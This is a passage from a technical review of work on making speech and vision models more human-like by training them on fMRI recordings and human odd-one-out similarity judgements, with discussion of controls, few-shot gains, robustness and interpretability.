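The models also did better on tests unrelated to the stories, including transcribing speech, identifying single words, detecting which speech sounds (phonemes) a clip contains, and choosing which of 46 actions a spoken command calls for. Only emotion recognition showed no consistent gain. The added recordings amounted to less than 0.7% of the original training audio.

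Moussa and colleagues ran a thorough set of controls, each of which kept the same stories and changed what the model learned from them:

- With fMRI responses that belonged to other parts of the stories, the models matched the brain less well than before tuning and also did worse on the other tests.
- Continuing Wav2vec2.0's original training on the story audio changed its test results very little.
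- When the target came from a larger speech model with 800 million parameters, the students did as well as before or slightly better, but generally not as well as with fMRI.
- With Wav2vec2.0 as the student and the text model GPT-2 or Llama 2 as the teacher, performance improved on two tests, and Llama 2 did slightly better than fMRI on both.

Shuffled targets hurt the speech models but helped the vision models, possibly because the training set-ups differed. The vision students had a task loss that preserved their ability to classify, so a meaningless target could act as a regularizer. In brain-tuning, the meaningless target was the only objective and could gradually overwrite what the model had learned. The models trained on correct fMRI targets also outperformed the untouched pretrained models, so their advantage over the shuffled-target models isn't just due to the harm caused by shuffling.

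These controls give stronger evidence that the content of the recordings matters than those in most vision studies, but they do not show that only a brain can supply that content. Brain-tuning helped most on the same two tests where the text models helped. Moussa and colleagues take this as evidence that fMRI adds information about what words mean. It also means that a text model, which can process unlimited text without a scanner, is at least as good a source for those tests.

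It's also debatable how semantic the two tests are. One is detecting phonemes, and the other is classifying sentences from a standard speech collection into three groups, which its designers chose to reveal dialects, to balance speech sounds and to add variety. A model could do well on both without understanding what a sentence means. The test with spoken commands comes closer to measuring understanding, although earlier work that Moussa and colleagues cite found that speech models solve such tasks mainly through sound. Their comparison of word pairs tests meaning more directly, and it found that in the later layers of tuned models, words with related meanings moved closer together relative to words that only sound alike.

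Brain-tuning did not significantly improve Whisper's predictions of the language areas, but it substantially raised Whisper's scores on the other tests, which had often been close to guessing. Better test results therefore need not come with a closer overall match to the brain. Whisper can transcribe speech well, so its encoder must already represent words and phonemes in some form. Brain-tuning probably made this information easier for a linear probe to extract, which is useful but different from adding understanding.

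### Which layers change, and how the gain scales

In a follow-up, *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) examined Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT layer by layer. In the pretrained models, the upper-middle layers best predicted responses in the language areas, and the last layers did little better than the first. After brain-tuning, these predictions improved towards the end of the network, so the last layers were the best. Predictions for the primary auditory areas changed less and became somewhat worse in the later layers.

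The linear probes showed the same shift. Early layers remained the best source of basic acoustic features, while phonemes and sentence types became easiest to read from the last layers. Word recognition hardly changed, perhaps because the pretrained models already did it well. Moussa and Toneva conclude that tuned models progress from sound to meaning in a more brain-like order and are therefore better models for studying how people process speech.

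This result also affects how to read the earlier gains, because the 2024 test scores, except for transcription, were averages over all of a model's layers. If a pretrained model's last layers are poor and tuning repairs them, the average rises even when the best layer improves much less. A developer who can choose the best layer of a pretrained model would then gain less than the averages suggest. However, the late layers matter for anyone who uses a model's final output. The improvement in transcription doesn't depend on the averaging, because it came after fine-tuning whole models.

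Researchers have also trained text and vision models on human brain recordings. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned BERT on fMRI and MEG recordings from people reading a chapter of a book. In vision, as Guo and colleagues recount, Khosla and Wehbe trained networks to predict fMRI activity in two areas that respond to faces and bodies. The networks could then detect faces and bodies, even though their training included no images of either. Fu and colleagues (2023) reported that aligning a model with human fMRI improved its recognition of emotions in videos.

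Moussa and colleagues found that a tuned HuBERT speech model with 90 million parameters came close to an untuned version with 320 million, both in predicting the language areas and on the other tests. But the gain from tuning shrank with larger models and with less fMRI data. Larger models may therefore need many more hours of recordings per person to benefit, and the 6.4 hours used in the study already came from the largest public fMRI dataset of its kind.

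## Human similarity judgements as the training target

Asking people which things are alike is much cheaper than recording their brains, and thousands of people can answer online. But their answers describe a geometry only indirectly. People find it hard to give the distance between a dog and a teapot as a number, so researchers often ask them to make choices instead and infer the distances from those.

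### From odd-one-out choices to a geometry

In the triplet odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. Someone who picks the teapot from a dog, a goldfish and a teapot has judged the dog and the goldfish to be the most similar pair. Each choice gives two inequalities: the dog and goldfish are more similar than the dog and teapot, and more similar than the goldfish and teapot. With enough overlapping triplets, few arrangements of the objects satisfy nearly all the inequalities.

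Disagreement between people shows how large the differences are. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of pictures i and j, the usual model gives the probability that a person pairs them and rejects k as

p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

If 80% of people pair the dog with the goldfish and 10% choose each of the other pairs, the dog-goldfish similarity is larger than each of the others by ln 8, or about 2.1. In a network, the similarity S is the inner product of two pictures' vectors, so fitting the choices is a form of relational matching with three inputs at a time.

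The largest dataset in the work below is THINGS, with 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. It covers 1,854 photographs, each of a different kind of object. These photographs form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people have judged less than half a percent of them. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time, and even an ideal model would match only about two-thirds of the time because people disagree.

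### A teacher fitted to people's choices

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, use THINGS to train a teacher and then use the teacher to train other vision models:

1. They take SigLIP-So400m, an image encoder trained on pictures and captions, and freeze it. They fit one affine map, x′ = Wx + b, so that the inner products of the mapped vectors predict people's choices. The targets are estimated probabilities for all three options, which preserve people's uncertainty.
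2. While fitting the map, they add the penalty λ‖W − cI‖², where I is the identity matrix and c is the average of W's diagonal entries. If W equals cI, the map only rescales and shifts the space, and every picture keeps its nearest neighbours. The penalty therefore protects the encoder's local structure.
3. They map all the ImageNet training images, sort them into 500 clusters and draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's probabilities for these triplets form a dataset called AligNet.
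4. They fine-tune each pretrained student until its own probabilities for the triplets match the teacher's. A second penalty keeps the student's weights close to their starting values.

The map raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The students have no projector, so the loss directly constrains the geometry of their final layer.

To test the students on different kinds of similarity, the researchers collected new data by asking 473 people to pick the odd one out of three images. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet.

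Agreement with people rose most on coarse triplets. Before tuning, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures and colours. After tuning, it placed lizards near other animals. Students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5 after tuning.

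### What the human judgements add

The teacher is a strong encoder, so students might improve by learning from it even without the human data. The preprint (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) includes a control in which students learn from the same teacher without step 1. It also tests the affine map alone, fitted to each student's frozen features. The table shows how often each model made the majority's choice on coarse triplets.

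| Student | Before tuning | Affine map only | Teacher without human fit | Teacher with human fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 36.10% | 40.96% | 56.15% | 67.72% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 42.99% | 66.73% | 53.55% | 66.06% |
| DINOv2 | 57.38% | 66.09% | 49.37% | 68.56% |
| SigLIP-B | 46.88% | 68.17% | 51.72% | 68.47% |

For ViT-B, the teacher gives about 63% of the improvement without being fitted to human judgements. For DINOv2, the unfitted teacher lowers agreement by 8 points, so the whole gain depends on that fitting.

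The affine map does almost as well as full training for SigLIP-B, and slightly better for CapPa. These two models' features must already have contained most of the information behind people's coarse judgements, but with the wrong weights on different directions, while ViT-B needed more than a reweighting.

The tuned students score above the human figure of 61.92%, which compares one person with the majority of the other four. A model that predicts the majority well can beat a typical individual without understanding similarity better than people do.

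The gains were smaller on fine triplets, and DINOv1, the predecessor of DINOv2, stayed at 62.92%. THINGS has only one picture of each kind of object, so its judgements provide little information about differences within a category.

### Few-shot learning and unfamiliar images

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the new geometry helps students learn. They trained a linear probe on each student with one labelled image per class. Tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of pet breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold.

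Students in the control, whose teacher had not been fitted to human judgements, did nearly as well, and Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the few-shot improvements "in large part" to the teacher and the distillation method. Fitting the teacher to human judgements added a small but statistically significant improvement. The choice of triplets mattered more. Random triplets gave substantially worse results than triplets drawn from clusters, and using ImageNet's class labels in place of clusters worked equally well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pulling together the representations of images in the same category, which doesn't require human similarity judgements.

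*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* argues that people's judgements matter more under distribution shift. The paper uses BREEDS, a group of tests in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles. Every student improved, and so did the original SigLIP teacher when fine-tuned on AligNet. Since a model can't learn much from its own unaltered similarities, the paper takes the teacher's improvement as a sign that the human data contributed.

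That evidence is suggestive, but the training triplets could also explain the result. BREEDS and AligNet both draw their pictures from ImageNet, so the tuning had probably already taught the students to group poodles with other dogs. A network trained on AligNet from random weights did almost as well as the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS tests. But it reached only about 27% on ordinary one-shot ImageNet classification, compared with 56% for SigLIP-B. Scoring students of the unfitted teacher on BREEDS would show how much the human judgements add.

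On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, tuning raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5. Gains on corrupted images and on drawings and sculptures averaged under 2 points, and the SigLIP models became slightly worse. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger encoder, the effect on such tests was negligible or harmful. As with other teachers, the weakest student networks gained the most.

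### How human alignment can damage a representation

Simpler methods can discard distinctions that the human judgements don't test, and the penalty in step 2 addresses this problem. Suppose one direction in a network's feature space separates animals from tools and another separates dog breeds. A map that erases the second direction could still predict nearly every choice in THINGS, because THINGS contains no comparisons between breeds, but no later classifier could distinguish the breeds.

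gLocal, a 2023 method from an overlapping group, was an earlier answer to this problem. It fits a linear map to the THINGS choices and adds a second loss, computed on a separate set of images, that preserves each image's nearest neighbours. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarizes the outcome: naive transformations reduce performance on other tasks, while gLocal maintains or slightly improves it. Leaving out the neighbour loss gave slightly better agreement with people but worse performance on other tasks. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, their newer map does as well as gLocal on those tasks without the extra images.

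When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned all of DINOv1 and SigLIP-B directly on THINGS, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the untuned models in almost every setting. The networks tuned on THINGS also predicted held-out human choices less well than those tuned on AligNet. The networks tuned on THINGS evidently overfit because its millions of judgements cover only 1,854 pictures.

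Costs also depend on what people compare. DreamSim, another 2023 method, fine-tunes vision models on NIGHTS, a set of about 20,000 triplets. Each contains a reference image and two generated variations of it, and people choose the variation that looks more like the reference. *Beginning with You* (2025), which trains an image encoder on these judgements before any captions, gives the loss for one triplet as

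max(0, m − y Δd)

Here Δd is the difference between the variations' distances from the reference, y is +1 or −1 depending on which variation people chose, and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the preferred variation is closer to the reference by at least m.

Sundaram and colleagues (2024) found that DreamSim-style tuning made models better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object, outlining objects and estimating depth, but worse on some standard tests of classifying natural photographs. This pattern is consistent with the judgements used for tuning. The two variations usually show much the same content, so people often have to decide by layout, position or pose. Those properties help with counting and outlining, but are mostly a distraction when the task is to name a flower or a dog breed.

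### Human likeness and learning ability

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used information theory to predict a U-shaped relation between a model's agreement with people and how well it learns from few examples. They found this relation across 491 vision models, where those with high or low agreement learned better than those in between.

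A simplified case shows why. Ask a person and a model whether picture a is more like b or c, and let q be the probability that they give the same answer. If both answers are equally common, the model's answer provides

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information about the person's. This is zero at q = 0.5 and about 0.53 at both q = 0.9 and q = 0.1. A model that reliably disagrees is as informative as one that reliably agrees, because a learner can reverse its answers. The model in the middle is the least useful.

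The U-shaped curve comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show what happens when training changes one model's geometry. If the same curve applies during training, making a very unhumanlike model's representations more like people's could make the model worse before it gets better.

The relation between capability and human likeness also varies with the kind of judgement. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation all reduced agreement with human perception of distorted images. But when people learned new categories or rewards, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* that larger networks, and those trained on more images, predicted people's choices better.

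Demircan and colleagues also tested three sets of human-aligned models. None consistently predicted people's choices better than its unaligned baseline, but two, gLocal and Harmonization, improved task accuracy on average. Harmonization trains a network to rely on the same parts of an image as people do.

The gain from gLocal may be partly circular. In the tasks, participants had to learn hidden features, such as how metallic or food-related an object is. These features came from a model of the THINGS similarity judgements. gLocal was trained on the same kind of data, which gave it an advantage on these features. Even so, it did not consistently learn in a more human way.

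### Features that people can interpret

A human-like geometry might also make a network easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) compared six vision transformers, two trained on labels and four others, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break each network's representation into features that ideally each respond to one concept. After seeing examples of a feature, participants either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

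Features were easier to interpret in networks that agreed more with people's coarse similarity judgements. On the THINGS dataset, the correlation was 0.84 for the clicking test and 0.85 for how well descriptions fitted the images. On the coarse triplets collected by Muttenthaler and colleagues, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.6, and neither was statistically significant. Agreement on fine similarity was not significantly related to interpretability. The strongest predictor of interpretability was how narrowly a feature's response was concentrated in one part of an image.

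Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to task performance, because they found no significant correlation with classification, segmentation or grouping. With six models, this is weak evidence that there is no relation. Even the correlation of −0.77 between segmentation accuracy and how well descriptions fitted was not significant, though it was almost as strong as the positive correlations for coarse similarity.

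The positive result is fragile too. Four of the six types of network also appear in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, whose untuned THINGS scores put them in exactly the reverse order:

| Network | Clicking score (Colin and colleagues; chance is 50) | THINGS accuracy (Muttenthaler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 34.92% |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 39.28% |
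| SigLIP-B | 71.4 | 43.20% |
| DINOv2-B | 71.0 | 51.24% |

The two groups used different training runs for the label-trained networks and may have computed similarity differently. Either difference could explain the conflict, so the correlation may not hold for other versions of these networks or other ways of scoring agreement.

This is a correlation across six models, not a test of imposing a human geometry on a network. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their tuned models, so one could test this directly by running the clicking and description tasks on the same network before and after tuning, with a student of the unfitted teacher as the control.
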